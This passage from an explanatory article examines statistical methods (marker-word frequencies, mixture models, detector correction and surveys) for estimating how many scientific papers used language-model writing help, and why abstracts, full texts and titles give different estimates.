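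Comparing the minimums of two collections can also mislead. Suppose researchers in one field use chatbots for 40% of their abstracts and leave the output as it is, so that a set of marker words is 50 percentage points more common in the AI-assisted abstracts than in human ones. The gap across the whole field is 40% of 50, or 20 points. In another field, researchers use chatbots for 60% of abstracts but remove most of the marker words, so the difference is 10 points and the gap across the field is 6. The second field uses AI more, but its minimum is less than a third as high. Kobak and colleagues say this may affect their own comparisons between countries, since native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a chatbot's unnatural words.

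## Estimates that try to go beyond the minimum

If researchers knew how often a marker word appears in AI-assisted texts, they could calculate the prevalence itself instead of a minimum. Solving the mixture equation for β gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Suppose a word appears in 25% of abstracts and would have appeared in 10% without chatbots. If 40% of AI-assisted abstracts contain it, β is 15/30, or 50%. If 70% do, β is 25%, and if all do, β is 17%. The word counts are the same in all three cases, so β cannot be determined from them alone. Nor can p_LLM be measured from abstracts written before chatbots, so every estimate of prevalence depends on some substitute for it.

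### Word sets that almost every AI-assisted text should contain

Holzwarth and colleagues get their tighter minimum by setting p_LLM to 1:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, 67 of every 100 abstracts were expected to lack the word "these", but only 50 did. That gap gives a minimum of 17%, which leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Dividing by 0.67 accounts for them and raises the minimum to 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

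The result is still too low if many AI-assisted abstracts lack the word. To reduce that problem, the researchers looked for a set of words so broad that almost every AI-assisted text would contain at least one. As in the earlier PubMed study, they built each set by taking every one of the 379 style words below a given frequency. A set of the 200 rarest words gave a minimum of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025. With the largest sets, nearly every human abstract contains one of the words too, so 1 − p_human approaches zero.

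The researchers tried 19 cut-offs, discarded any with a standard error (a measure of chance error) above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum. At that cut-off, nearly all the texts usually contained at least one of the words. They reasoned that p_LLM must also be close to 1, so they treated the minimum as an estimate of the prevalence itself.

This gave 31% for abstracts published in 2024, compared with about 14% from the frequency gap in the earlier PubMed study. The estimate for 2025 abstracts was 53%. The figures for full papers, which have more places where AI help can show, were 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025.

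The new formula explains only part of the rise from 14% to 31%. The earlier figure covers PubMed abstracts in general, while the new one covers open-access papers in PubMed Central (PMC) that have the usual four sections, from introduction to discussion. The baseline also changed, from one extrapolated from two years of data to a straight line fitted to the five years from 2018 to 2022.

A simulation supports the method. The researchers generated 100,000 artificial texts and 500 marker words, which appeared in 4% of human texts on average and were between 1.5 and 6 times as common in AI-assisted ones. They mixed the two kinds of text in known proportions, then estimated the share that was AI-assisted. The method's estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share, while the estimate from the largest frequency gap was often far too low.

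However, the simulation was easier than the real task. Human vocabulary did not change between the simulated baseline and the simulated AI era, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The words also appeared independently, which makes AI-assisted texts without any marker word extremely rare. For example, if 40 independent words each appear in 4% of human texts and 15% of AI-assisted ones, about 20% of human texts and 0.15% of AI-assisted texts contain none of them.

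### Marker words that appear together

In real papers, marker words tend to appear together rather than independently. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 marker terms in over 2.4 million PMC full texts. The share of papers using "delve" that also used "underscore" rose from 7% in 2022 to 59% in 2024. Over the same period, the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.032 to 0.449, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

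Some of this correlation would arise even if the words were independent within AI-assisted papers. If chatbots make both words more common, a paper with "delve" is more likely to be AI-assisted, and so more likely to contain "underscore".

That explanation falls short if AI use is as common as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate. "Underscore" appeared in about 20% of PMC papers in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2022. If 52% of the 2024 papers were AI-assisted and the rest used the word at the 2022 rate, about 35% of the AI-assisted papers contained it. If "delve" and "underscore" appeared independently of each other in AI-assisted papers, no more than about 35% of papers with "delve" should have contained "underscore", even if all of them were AI-assisted. The comparison with the 59% figure is rough because that figure comes from downloaded papers and the 20% from a database search, but raising the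 20% to 25% would still give a prediction of only about 45%.

Long papers have more room for both words, which probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that some authors have a chatbot rewrite everything while others ask it to fix a few sentences. Suppose 60% of texts are AI-assisted, but in half of those the chatbot made only light corrections and added no marker words. With the 40 words from the example above, the formula would detect only the heavily rewritten half and give 30%, which is a valid minimum but a poor estimate of how many texts are AI-assisted.

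Even when q is high, treating p_LLM as 1 can give an estimate well below the true share if p_human is also high. If q is 0.95 and p_human is 0.84, the formula gives 69%, assuming that every AI-assisted text contains at least one of the words. If only 97% of them do, the true share is 0.11/0.13, or 85%.

### When the tighter minimum is too high

Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error in the baseline. Holzwarth and colleagues used one set of 251 words to compare countries. At least one of these words appeared in 83% of all full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, and the resulting estimate of 68% implies a baseline of about 84%. The calculations below keep q at 95% and change only the baseline:

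| Assumed baseline | Frequency gap | Result after dividing by 1 − p_human |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 points | 75% |
| 84% | 11 points | 69% |
| 88% | 7 points | 58% |

Errors of a few points are realistic. When Lee tested sets of Korean marker words on years before ChatGPT, the false gaps reached 2.9 points. An error of that size in the middle row would reduce the result from 69% to about 62%.

The limit on the standard error does little to prevent this, because the standard error measures how far word frequencies strayed from a straight line between 2018 and 2022, not whether the line would have continued. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by a journal editor, quotes a study which estimates that over half of recent astronomy papers had AI assistance. The study makes the same point about its own estimate. With hundreds of thousands of papers, its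 researchers write, "statistical precision is not the obstacle". The difficulty is that nobody can observe how often the words would have appeared without language models.

Unlike the simple frequency gap, the new formula gives a guaranteed minimum only if authors who use chatbots would otherwise have used the marker words at least as often as other authors. Suppose half of all authors use a chatbot. Without it, 75% of their papers would have contained a word from the set, compared with 93% of other authors' papers, for an overall baseline of 84%. If every AI-assisted paper now contains one of the words, q is 96.5%. The simple gap is 12.5 points, which is a valid minimum, but the new formula gives 12.5/16, or 78%, well above the true share of 50%.

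This may affect the real figures, because marker words used to be rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and those countries now have higher estimated AI use. The separate estimates for 2025 were 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Weighting these by each group's number of papers in the whole sample gives an average of about 61%, compared with 68% when all papers are analysed together. This is only a rough check, because the paper counts cover 2017 to 2025 and some papers have no recorded country.

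Holzwarth and colleagues call their approach "unbiased", which is true only if the baseline is right, almost every AI-assisted text contains a word from the set, and AI users would have written like non-users without AI. Their estimate of 31% for 2024 abstracts is probably closer to the truth than the simple gap's 14%, since the simple gap must miss many AI-assisted abstracts. But unlike the simple gap, their estimate isn't guaranteed to be a minimum when the baseline is correct.

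### Generating the missing text

Another way to estimate p_LLM is to have a language model produce text and count the words in it. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method on 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and from 15 Nature journals.

Asking a model to write a paper from a title would have produced invented results, so the researchers had a model summarise a human-written paragraph as an outline, then write a full paragraph from the outline. The new paragraph has roughly the same content as the original but a model's wording. For every word in the vocabulary, they measured the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it.

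These shares give the probability of any sentence under each source. Suppose one word appears in 1% of human sentences and 4% of AI sentences, and another appears in 30% and 20%. A sentence that contains the first but not the second has a probability of 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 under human writing and 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032 under AI writing, so it is 4.6 times as likely to come from a model's writing as from a person's. The full calculation multiplies such terms for every word in the vocabulary. It then chooses the β that makes all the sentences in the collection most probable, by maximising the sum of

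log [(1 − β) × P_human(sentence) + β × P_LLM(sentence)]

With only one word, this method gives the same answer as dividing the frequency gap by p_LLM − p_human. Using the whole vocabulary adds evidence, including from words that chatbots use less often than people do. The result, β, is a share of sentences, not of papers. If a model rewrote two of the ten sentences in every abstract, β would be 20%, even though every abstract was AI-assisted.

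To test the method, Liang and colleagues measured human word frequencies in 2020 papers and mixed AI sentences into text from 2022 papers written before ChatGPT's release. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true AI share, which ranged from 0% to 25%. This shows that the method can remain accurate despite about two years of change in human writing. However, the researchers generated the AI sentences themselves, and scientists may use models differently.

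In September 2024, the estimate was 22.5% for computer science abstracts on arXiv and 7.7% for mathematics abstracts. But the method had given 2.5% for mathematics abstracts in November 2022, when the true share was close to zero, so about a third of the 7.7% could be error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones.

They also had a model proofread 1,000 abstracts from each of several fields, and the estimated AI share rose by only about one percentage point. They intended this, because they wanted to measure substantial changes and not corrections to spelling and grammar, so their figures leave out much of what counts as AI-assisted writing under the broad definition.

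Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, gave GPT-3.5 abstracts from before ChatGPT and a simpler prompt, "Revise the following sentences," then measured how much each word's frequency changed. In computer science abstracts, "significant" became about twice as common, while "is" fell from 2.01 to 1.73 uses per abstract.

If real abstracts then averaged 1.91 uses of "is", the frequency would have fallen by 0.10 out of a possible 0.28, which suggests that 36% of the text had gone through ChatGPT. Different words give different answers, so Geng and Trotta combined them by least squares:

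estimated share = Σ(h × x) / Σ(x²)

Here h is the observed change in a word's frequency and x is the change expected if ChatGPT revised every abstract. The sums run over the chosen words, and words with large expected changes have the most influence. To choose the words, the researchers mixed revised and unrevised abstracts in known proportions and looked for the word sets that best recovered those proportions. For computer science abstracts submitted between October 2023 and early January 2024, the estimate was about 35%.

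### Why computer science came out at both 18% and 35%

An earlier version of Liang and colleagues' study put the share for computer science abstracts in February 2024 at 18%. This is half of Geng and Trotta's figure, which is for an earlier date, so growing AI use can't explain the difference.

Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. As an invented example, suppose a word used to appear in 2% of abstracts and now appears in 6%. If having AI revise an abstract raises the word's frequency to 13%, β is 4/11, or 36%. If having AI write from an outline raises it to 24%, β is 4/22, or 18%. The more a prompt changes the text, the less AI use is needed to explain the same observed change in vocabulary.

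Geng and Trotta saw this effect in their own tests. Most of their estimates were too high when they prepared the test abstracts with a slightly different prompt, which asked ChatGPT to "rewrite" a paragraph "from an academic paper". So they call the 35% a measure of ChatGPT's "impact" relative to one prompt, not the share of authors who used it. It could mean that 35% of the text had a plain revision, or that 70% had a revision half as strong. If everyone used a prompt that changed the text more than theirs, the figure could exceed 100%.

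The methods differ in more than the prompt. Geng and Trotta assumed that human word frequencies would stay at their average from before mid-2021. They also selected particular words, while Liang and colleagues used the full vocabulary. Published results do not show how much each choice affected the estimates.

Lee's Korean figures for 2026 vary in the same way. If authors had models draft their abstracts, the vocabulary implies that 77% to 97% of abstracts were AI-assisted. If they had models rewrite existing drafts, the range is 66% to 90%. Allowing for statistical error widens the drafting range so that it runs from 58% to above 100%, although a share of abstracts cannot exceed 100%. Lee presents these figures as scenarios, not estimates of prevalence, but also concludes that light polishing alone could not have produced the observed vocabulary.

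Reference text also goes out of date. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5 favour "beyond" and "via" in paper titles, and that these words did not become clearly more common than predicted until 2025. Reference text from GPT-3.5 would therefore be a poor guide to AI-assisted papers written in 2026.

Papers whose authors disclose AI help, like those in *Lexical Diffusion*, would be more realistic reference text than anything researchers can generate. In principle, researchers could measure p_LLM directly from them. But Peking University researchers found disclosures in only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Authors who disclose may also use AI differently from the many who use it without saying so. Papers without a disclosure can't serve as a purely human comparison either, because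 many are probably AI-assisted.

### Comparing how heavily articles use marker words

Document frequency counts a paper that uses "underscore" six times the same as one that uses it once, although the first is much more unusual. Kousha and Thelwall found that the share of PMC papers using the word at least six times rose about a hundredfold, from 0.013% in 2022 to 1.37% in 2025, while the share using it at all rose about tenfold.

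Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, made use of this. The study scored 7.3 million articles from four publishers by how often they used 228 words that had become much more common after 2022. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, Siler then measured how far the distribution of these rates overlapped with the distribution from before chatbots. The invented figures below show how an overlap can become an estimate:

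| Marker words per 1,000 words | Human articles | AI-assisted articles | All articles, if 60% are AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 80% | 5% | 35% |
| 1 to 2 | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| Over 2 | 5% | 65% | 41% |

The overlap between the human distribution and the current one is the sum of the smaller figure in each row, which is 35 + 15 + 5 = 55%. The remaining 45% is the estimate of AI use. It is too low because some AI-assisted articles have rates that are also normal for human articles.

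The remainder is the total variation distance between the current distribution and the human one. It equals β multiplied by the distance between the distributions for AI-assisted and human articles, which is 0.75 in this example. Reading the 45% as the prevalence assumes that this second distance is 1, meaning that no AI-assisted article has a rate found in human writing. The method therefore gives another minimum, which also depends on the baseline. If human authors started using the 228 words more often for other reasons, the estimate would be too high.

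Siler's estimates were 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues' figures for full papers in the same years were 19%, 52% and 77%. They attribute the gap between the 2025 figures to the overlap method's downward bias, but Siler's articles came from all fields and theirs only from biomedicine and the life sciences. Siler also found that AI influence ranged from subtle wording changes to articles that were mostly or entirely generated. An overlap method probably misses many of the subtle cases.

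### Correcting a detector's count

Researchers can also use a detector's flags as the signal. The mixture equation then gives

β = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate replaces p_LLM, and researchers can measure it on labelled AI texts. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely those texts match the ones being studied.

Visokay and colleagues applied this reasoning to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to August 2026. Their main detector was a downloadable version of Pangram. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in standard test collections, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The researchers therefore estimated separate false-positive rates for different languages, text lengths and types of website, because using the 1% figure would have made AI text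 appear common on the web years before ChatGPT.

When the false-positive rate is this high, even a small change in it can noticeably alter the estimate, however well the rate was first measured. The researchers estimate that about 20% of bilingual pages contained AI text in August 2026. With a detection rate of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 28.5%, the detector would flag about 37% of such pages, and most of the flags would be wrong. If the false-positive rate had risen to 30.5% since it was measured, the same share of flagged pages would imply a prevalence of only 16%. The researchers' full model allows for some change of this kind and also uses a second detector.

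Detection rates varied even more. The downloadable Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the AI text in different English collections. Some of the highest figures came from a collection its developers had used to train it. Excluding that collection lowered the average detection rate for fully AI-written English from 90% to 72.5%. Including it would have made the estimated prevalence about 20% too low, because the estimate would have been corrected for too few missed texts. The much lower detection rate for other languages is also uncertain, because the labelled examples came from models of around 2023.

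The second detector was Binoculars, which the researchers ran only on English and bilingual pages. Both detectors, one or neither may flag a page, and the frequencies of these outcomes give more information than a single flag rate. But the researchers' model assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. This was nearly true for human pages. Of 1.77 million pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278, compared with 5,422 expected if the errors were independent. On AI text, their misses were moderately correlated, so the model treats two missing flags as stronger evidence of human authorship than they are and underestimates the prevalence of AI text. The researchers left out the commercial Pangram 4 because its misses overlapped heavily with those of the downloadable version, so including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

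Their estimate for all pages in August 2026 was about 24%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval includes uncertainty about the detectors' error rates, but it can't account for AI text on the web that is unlike any of the labelled examples.

Many other studies report a detector's count without correcting it for missed texts. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI writing in 29% of US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and none before 2023. The lack of earlier detections suggests a very low false-positive rate, so the corrected share would be roughly 29% divided by the detection rate. In the August 2026 experiment on editing, Pangram flagged 97% of newly generated abstracts and 64% of older abstracts that a model had rewritten. Those detection rates would give corrected shares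 of 30% and 45%, respectively. The corrected figure would therefore depend on how students used AI, just as the mixture models' estimates depend on the prompts used.

Estimates also depend on the unit counted. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran Pangram on economics papers in 300-word windows. Almost half of those on arXiv had at least one flagged window. This does not mean that AI wrote half of the text, because a paper with one AI-written paragraph and a paper with fifty each count once. Liang and colleagues count sentences, so the paper with fifty would add far more to their estimate.

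### Comparing the estimates with surveys

The estimates for scientific writing in 2024 range from about 14% to 52%, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Substitute for the missing rate | What it measured | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | None: the gap itself is a minimum | PubMed abstracts | at least 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Word frequencies in paragraphs written from outlines | Sentences in computer science abstracts, September | 22.5% |
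| Holzwarth and colleagues | Assumes nearly every AI-assisted text has a word from the set | PMC abstracts | 31% |
| Siler | Assumes AI-assisted and human articles have different marker rates | Full articles from four publishers | 36% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Same as for PMC abstracts | PMC full papers | 52% |

Surveys don't need the missing rate because they ask researchers directly about their AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues compiled ten surveys and consider their own estimates consistent with the results. In the latest, which the publisher Wiley ran in July and August 2025, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing assistance such as copy-editing and translation. This is close to the estimate of 77% for full papers in 2025.

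The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because surveys from a single year vary as much as the estimates do. Of 5,229 researchers questioned in spring 2024, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In a survey of 816 researchers that ended in April 2024, 50% had used it to fix grammar or rephrase text. In another, of 226 medical researchers, 8% had used it for writing and 8% for editing. One can find a survey to match almost any of the 2024 estimates in the table.

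Surveys also count people, while the other methods count texts. A researcher who used a chatbot on one of ten papers can answer yes, which makes the share of users higher than the share of papers. Co-authorship has the opposite effect, because a paper can contain AI-assisted text even if only one of its authors used a chatbot. If three authors each have an independent 40% chance of using a chatbot on their part of a paper, 78% of such papers will contain some AI-assisted text. Wiley's question went to only a few hundred people, some of whom worked outside academia. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

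Some survey respondents probably hide their AI use. Times Higher Education reports that only about one in 40 papers suspected of AI use disclosed it, and the researchers suggest stigma as a reason. Under-reporting is probably smaller in anonymous surveys, because admitting AI use there carries less risk than in a published paper, but nobody knows by how much.

People who truthfully say they used a model may also have left few traces of it in their text. *Current status of medical students' use of large language models* reports that 27% of students in 2024 and 88% in 2025 said they had used a model for their graduation thesis. The most common use was getting writing suggestions, and nearly half of the users in the two years combined thought the model had contributed between 10% and 30% of the writing. A student who asked for suggestions and then wrote every sentence would count as a user in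 the survey, but a detector or a word count would be unlikely to find that help in the finished thesis.

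## Why searching only titles and abstracts undercounts

Estimates of AI use also depend on how much of each paper researchers search. Many prevalence studies search only abstracts, which are easy to collect by the million, while full texts are often behind paywalls or in formats that are hard to process. Abstracts can give much lower figures. When Thelwall and Kousha searched the abstracts and full texts of the same MDPI articles, they found "underscores" in 22.8% of full texts from 2025 but only 1.9% of abstracts. Since 2021, the share had risen by 22 percentage points in full texts and about 2 points in abstracts.

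Such a difference could arise in two ways. Some authors may use a chatbot only on the body of the paper and write the abstract themselves. Others may use it on the abstract too, but the abstract is so short that no marker word appears. A search of abstracts misses the AI-assisted paper in both cases, but it is wrong about the abstract itself only in the second.

### How length affects the chance of finding a marker word

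Suppose a word occurs at a steady average rate and is equally likely to appear anywhere in a text. The chance that the text contains it at least once is then

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rate × length)

where e is about 2.718 and rate × length is the expected number of occurrences. In the biomedical papers that Holzwarth and colleagues studied, the median abstract has 248 words, and the median lengths of the four main sections add up to about 4,900. The table applies the formula to these lengths with invented rates:

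| Marker (uses per 1,000 words, human and AI) | Text | Human texts containing it | AI texts containing it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word (0.1 and 1) | Abstract | 2% | 22% | 20 points |
| One rare word (0.1 and 1) | Body | 39% | 99% | 61 points |
| One common word (1 and 2) | Abstract | 22% | 39% | 17 points |
| One common word (1 and 2) | Body | 99.3% | 99.99% | 1 point |
| Any of ten rare words (1 and 10 in total) | Abstract | 22% | 92% | 70 points |
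| Any of ten rare words (1 and 10 in total) | Body | 99.3% | 100% | 1 point |

The gaps are the ones researchers would find if a model had helped with every text, so the true prevalence is 100% in every row. The rare word gives a minimum of 61% in the body but only 20% in the abstract. The model uses the word at the same rate in both, so the difference comes entirely from the body's greater length.

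The common word works better in abstracts. Nearly every full paper already contains it, so chatbot use can hardly increase that share. The same happens with a set of ten rare words, which is the best marker in the table for abstracts but almost useless for full papers. Full texts therefore need different markers from abstracts. The rare word's gap is largest in texts of about 2,600 words, while the common word's gap is largest in texts of about 700.

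This explains why Kobak and colleagues had to track so many words to study abstracts. Their set of 291 rare words had a gap of 13.6 points in PubMed abstracts from 2024. In full papers from PubMed Central (PMC), the forms of "underscore" alone had a gap of roughly 16 points that year, based on Kousha and Thelwall's figures.

The formula is only approximate, because authors do not spread words evenly through a paper. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. It tested 14,484 words, counting all forms of a word as one, and found 796 whose use surged after 2022. Relative to the amount of text, these words were about twice as frequent in abstracts as in the body. The ratio was the same before chatbots, so it seems to arise because abstracts summarise and emphasise.

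Thelwall and Kousha's data make it possible to test the formula with this correction. If an MDPI article is about 20 times as long as its abstract, as in PMC, and uses these words half as often per 1,000 words, the expected number of occurrences is ten times as high in the full text:

| Word and year | Abstracts containing it | Predicted for full texts | Actual figure for full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
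| crucial, 2021 | 3.3% | 28% | 29.8% |
| crucial, 2025 | 7.9% | 56% | 60.6% |
| enhance, 2025 | 11.6% | 71% | 65.3% |
| underscores, 2025 | 1.9% | 17% | 22.8% |
| facilitate, 2025 | 1.8% | 17% | 35.6% |

The predictions are close for "crucial" and "enhance", so length and the ordinary style of abstracts can explain most of the difference between abstracts and full texts for those words. But "facilitate" appears in twice as many full texts as predicted, presumably because authors use it more in the body than the correction assumes. Some words, such as "harnessed" and "crucially", became more common in full texts between 2021 and 2025 but less common in abstracts. Thelwall and Kousha conclude that abstracts are a reasonable proxy for full texts when researchers combine many words, but a poor one for any single word.

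Length also complicates comparisons between types of paper. In 2025, "underscore" appeared in 44% of the review articles in PMC, 29.9% of research papers and 27.9% of case reports. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that reviews score highest partly because they are longer. The word was already more common in reviews in 2022, when it appeared in 4.2% of them and 3.2% of research papers. By the formula, that means about 1.3 times as many expected occurrences per review. The same ratio in 2025 would put reviews at 37%, so length and other long-standing differences explain about half of their lead over research papers. For case reports, which were at 1.1% in 2022, the same calculation gives only 11% in 2025. The actual figure was 27.9%, which suggests that people writing case reports used chatbots more often or more heavily than people writing research papers.

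### The same search in abstracts and full texts

Gray tested how much it matters which text is searched, across all fields, using Dimensions, a database that can search the full text of many papers. He took 15 marker words from earlier studies and sorted them into four groups by how common they were and how sharply their use had risen.

For each group, Gray counted the articles from each year that contained at least one of the words. As with his colour words, he projected the count to 2024 using the fastest yearly growth before ChatGPT. The articles in excess of this projection are "surplus papers". For example, "additionally" had never grown by more than 9% in a year before ChatGPT, but grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Gray also counted articles with two different marker words, since a pair is less likely to appear by chance.

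| Words searched for | Surplus in full texts, 2024 | Surplus in titles and abstracts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| potential, significant, these | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| capabilities, comprehensive, effectively, enhance | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| additionally, crucial, valuable | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| invaluable, methodically, noteworthy, pivotal, strategically | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| Any two of the eight words in the last two groups | 12.2% | 1.4% |
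| red, blue, yellow (control) | 0.6% | 0.0% |

All the percentages are shares of the year's articles. For the very common words in the top row, Gray got almost the same result from searching full text as from searching titles and abstracts. For pairs of rarer words, the full-text search found more than eight times as many surplus papers, about 731,000 compared with 87,000.

Requiring two marker words misses AI use more often in short texts than in long ones. If a model uses each of two words once per 1,000 words, independently of the other, both will appear in 99% of bodies but only 5% of abstracts. Only about 1.7% of 2024 articles had such a pair in their title or abstract, so the growth projection does not explain the low estimate. Even with a baseline of zero, the estimate could not have exceeded 1.7%.

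Gray's figures for abstracts are also well below the 13.5% that Kobak and colleagues found in PubMed. This may be partly because PubMed covers only biomedicine, but Gray also used three to five marker words at a time, while Kobak's larger set had 291. The undercount therefore depends on the markers used as well as the text searched.

Even Gray's full-text estimate of 12.2% is probably too low for papers whose full text Dimensions can search. Only about 68% of the 2024 articles matched "potential", "significant" or "these", although almost any full-length paper in English would contain at least one of them. For many articles, the database presumably has only the title and abstract, or a text in another language, but these articles still count in the denominator. They may also explain why the surplus for the most common words was 5.9% in full texts, when the length formula predicts a value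 close to zero.

### Which parts of a paper show the most AI use

Holzwarth and colleagues compared parts of the same PMC papers, using their tighter minimum estimate of AI use. They chose a separate set of marker words for each part to suit its length. For 2025, the estimates were 53% for abstracts and 77% for full papers, meaning the four main sections without the abstract. For December 2025 alone, they were 68% and 89%.

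If those figures are right, at least 21% of papers in December had AI help in the body but none that the method could detect in the abstract. Some of those authors probably wrote their own abstracts, while others probably used a chatbot that left too little evidence for the method to find.

To remove the effect of length, the researchers cut a random 255-word sample from each part and repeated the analysis:

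| Part of paper | Median length in words | Estimate from whole part, December 2025 | Estimate from 255-word samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 5,156 | 89% | 40% |

At equal length, abstracts give about the same estimate of AI use as Discussion sections and a much higher one than the other three sections. A random 255 words from the body gives an estimate of only 40%. The abstract is therefore one of the best short passages to check for AI use, but it gives a lower estimate than the full paper because the body has about 20 times as many words in which a chatbot could have helped.

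The sample estimates are rougher than their standard errors of two to four points suggest. The average for the four main sections, weighted by median length, is about 49%, but random samples of the full paper give 40%. The method assumes that nearly every AI-assisted text contains a marker word. This is less likely to be true of 255 words about laboratory procedure than of 255 words about a study's implications, so the estimate for Methods may be too low. Holzwarth and colleagues suggest that the Methods estimate may also fall sharply, from 54% to 32%, because authors use AI on only some parts of the section.

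Studies that estimate the share of AI-modified sentences mostly agree on how the parts of a paper rank. Because they measure a share, a longer text doesn't automatically score higher. In computer science papers on arXiv, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found the highest share in abstracts and the lowest in sections on experiments. The difference between abstracts and introductions was small. Liang and colleagues' estimates for September 2024 were about 23% for abstracts and 20% for introductions in computer science, and 9% for both in Nature journals.

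*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found much lower shares of AI-assisted writing in Methods and Results sections than in the Introduction and Discussion. The study therefore measured only those last two sections, in papers where they had at least 30 sentences combined. This gives the method more evidence for each paper, but the result does not represent its full text.

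Evanko and Di Natale found a similar ranking when they ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research's ten journals (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). In 2024, the detector flagged AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections. False positives cannot explain the difference, since it had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts and 0.07% of methods sections before ChatGPT's release.

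Length may explain some of the difference between abstracts and methods sections. Evanko and Di Natale classified each text by its average score, so one AI-written paragraph affects the result less in a long methods section than in an abstract. Length has the opposite effect in a marker-word search, where a single use is enough for a match, so longer texts are more likely to match.

Longer texts are also more likely to be flagged when a single suspicious passage is enough. Richard She, in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), ran Pangram on papers from 13 biomedical journals, excluding their methods sections. It flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of papers from 2025 and in none of 1,000 papers from 2021. In the most selective journals, such as *Nature* and *Cell*, the few flagged passages were almost always near the end, in the concluding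 remarks or limitations section. A search of abstracts would have missed most of those papers.

The 12.4% is far below Holzwarth and colleagues' 77% for the same year. The studies cover different journals and measure different things. Pangram is meant to flag passages that a model largely wrote, while a marker word can come from light editing.

Detectors can also have more trouble with abstracts than with longer sections. Richard She removed sections from ten human-written papers and had models write replacements. Pangram fully flagged every replacement from three of the models. For ChatGPT 5.1, which had just come out, Pangram fully flagged seven of ten abstracts, eight of ten introductions and nine of ten discussions. It flagged most of the text in the other three introductions and discussions. The samples are too small to measure the difference, but a longer section gives a detector several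 chances to find signs of AI writing.

These studies suggest that authors use at least as much AI per sentence in abstracts as in the body. The stable ratio that Bekkerman and colleagues found also suggests that chatbots have changed both parts, because the ratio would have risen if AI vocabulary had spread mainly through abstracts. An abstract reveals less of a paper's AI use than the full text does because it is short and a chatbot may have helped with other parts.

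### Titles and translated abstracts

Titles give an even lower minimum estimate. A title of 15 words would contain the rare word from the first table about 1.5% of the time if a model wrote it, and 0.15% of the time if a person did. The word would give a minimum of only 1.3% even if models had written every title in the collection.

Researchers who study titles therefore look for words that chatbots particularly favour there. *'AI-navigating' or 'AI-sinking'?* (Comas-Forgas, Koulouris and Kouis, 2025) examined verbs in research article titles. According to Kousha and Thelwall, it found that "unveiling", "enhancing" and "exploring" had become much more common in the Scopus database, especially after 2023. Kousha and Thelwall's own search found that the share of Scopus titles containing a form of "unveil" rose from 0.04% in 2022 to 0.26% in 2024, more than a sixfold increase but a rise of only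 0.22 percentage points.

Such a rise is good evidence that chatbots have influenced titles, but it is almost useless for estimating how many papers had AI help. AI use in a title is also only loosely linked to AI use in the rest of the paper. An author may write the whole paper alone and then ask a chatbot for ten possible titles, or choose the title personally and have a chatbot rewrite the rest.

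Searching abstracts can also overstate AI use in the body. Many journals that publish in languages other than English require an English abstract. If a Brazilian author writes an article in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate only the abstract, the abstract may contain "underscores" even though the author used no AI for the rest of the article. Kousha and Thelwall mention this possibility but do not measure how common it is. A full-text search for English marker words could not show whether AI was used in the body, because the body is in Portuguese. Holzwarth and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding papers not in English.

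### Labelling authors as AI users from their abstracts

An undercount matters more when researchers use abstracts to decide which scientists use AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* to find out whether language models make scientists more productive. They analysed preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a repository mainly for the social sciences.

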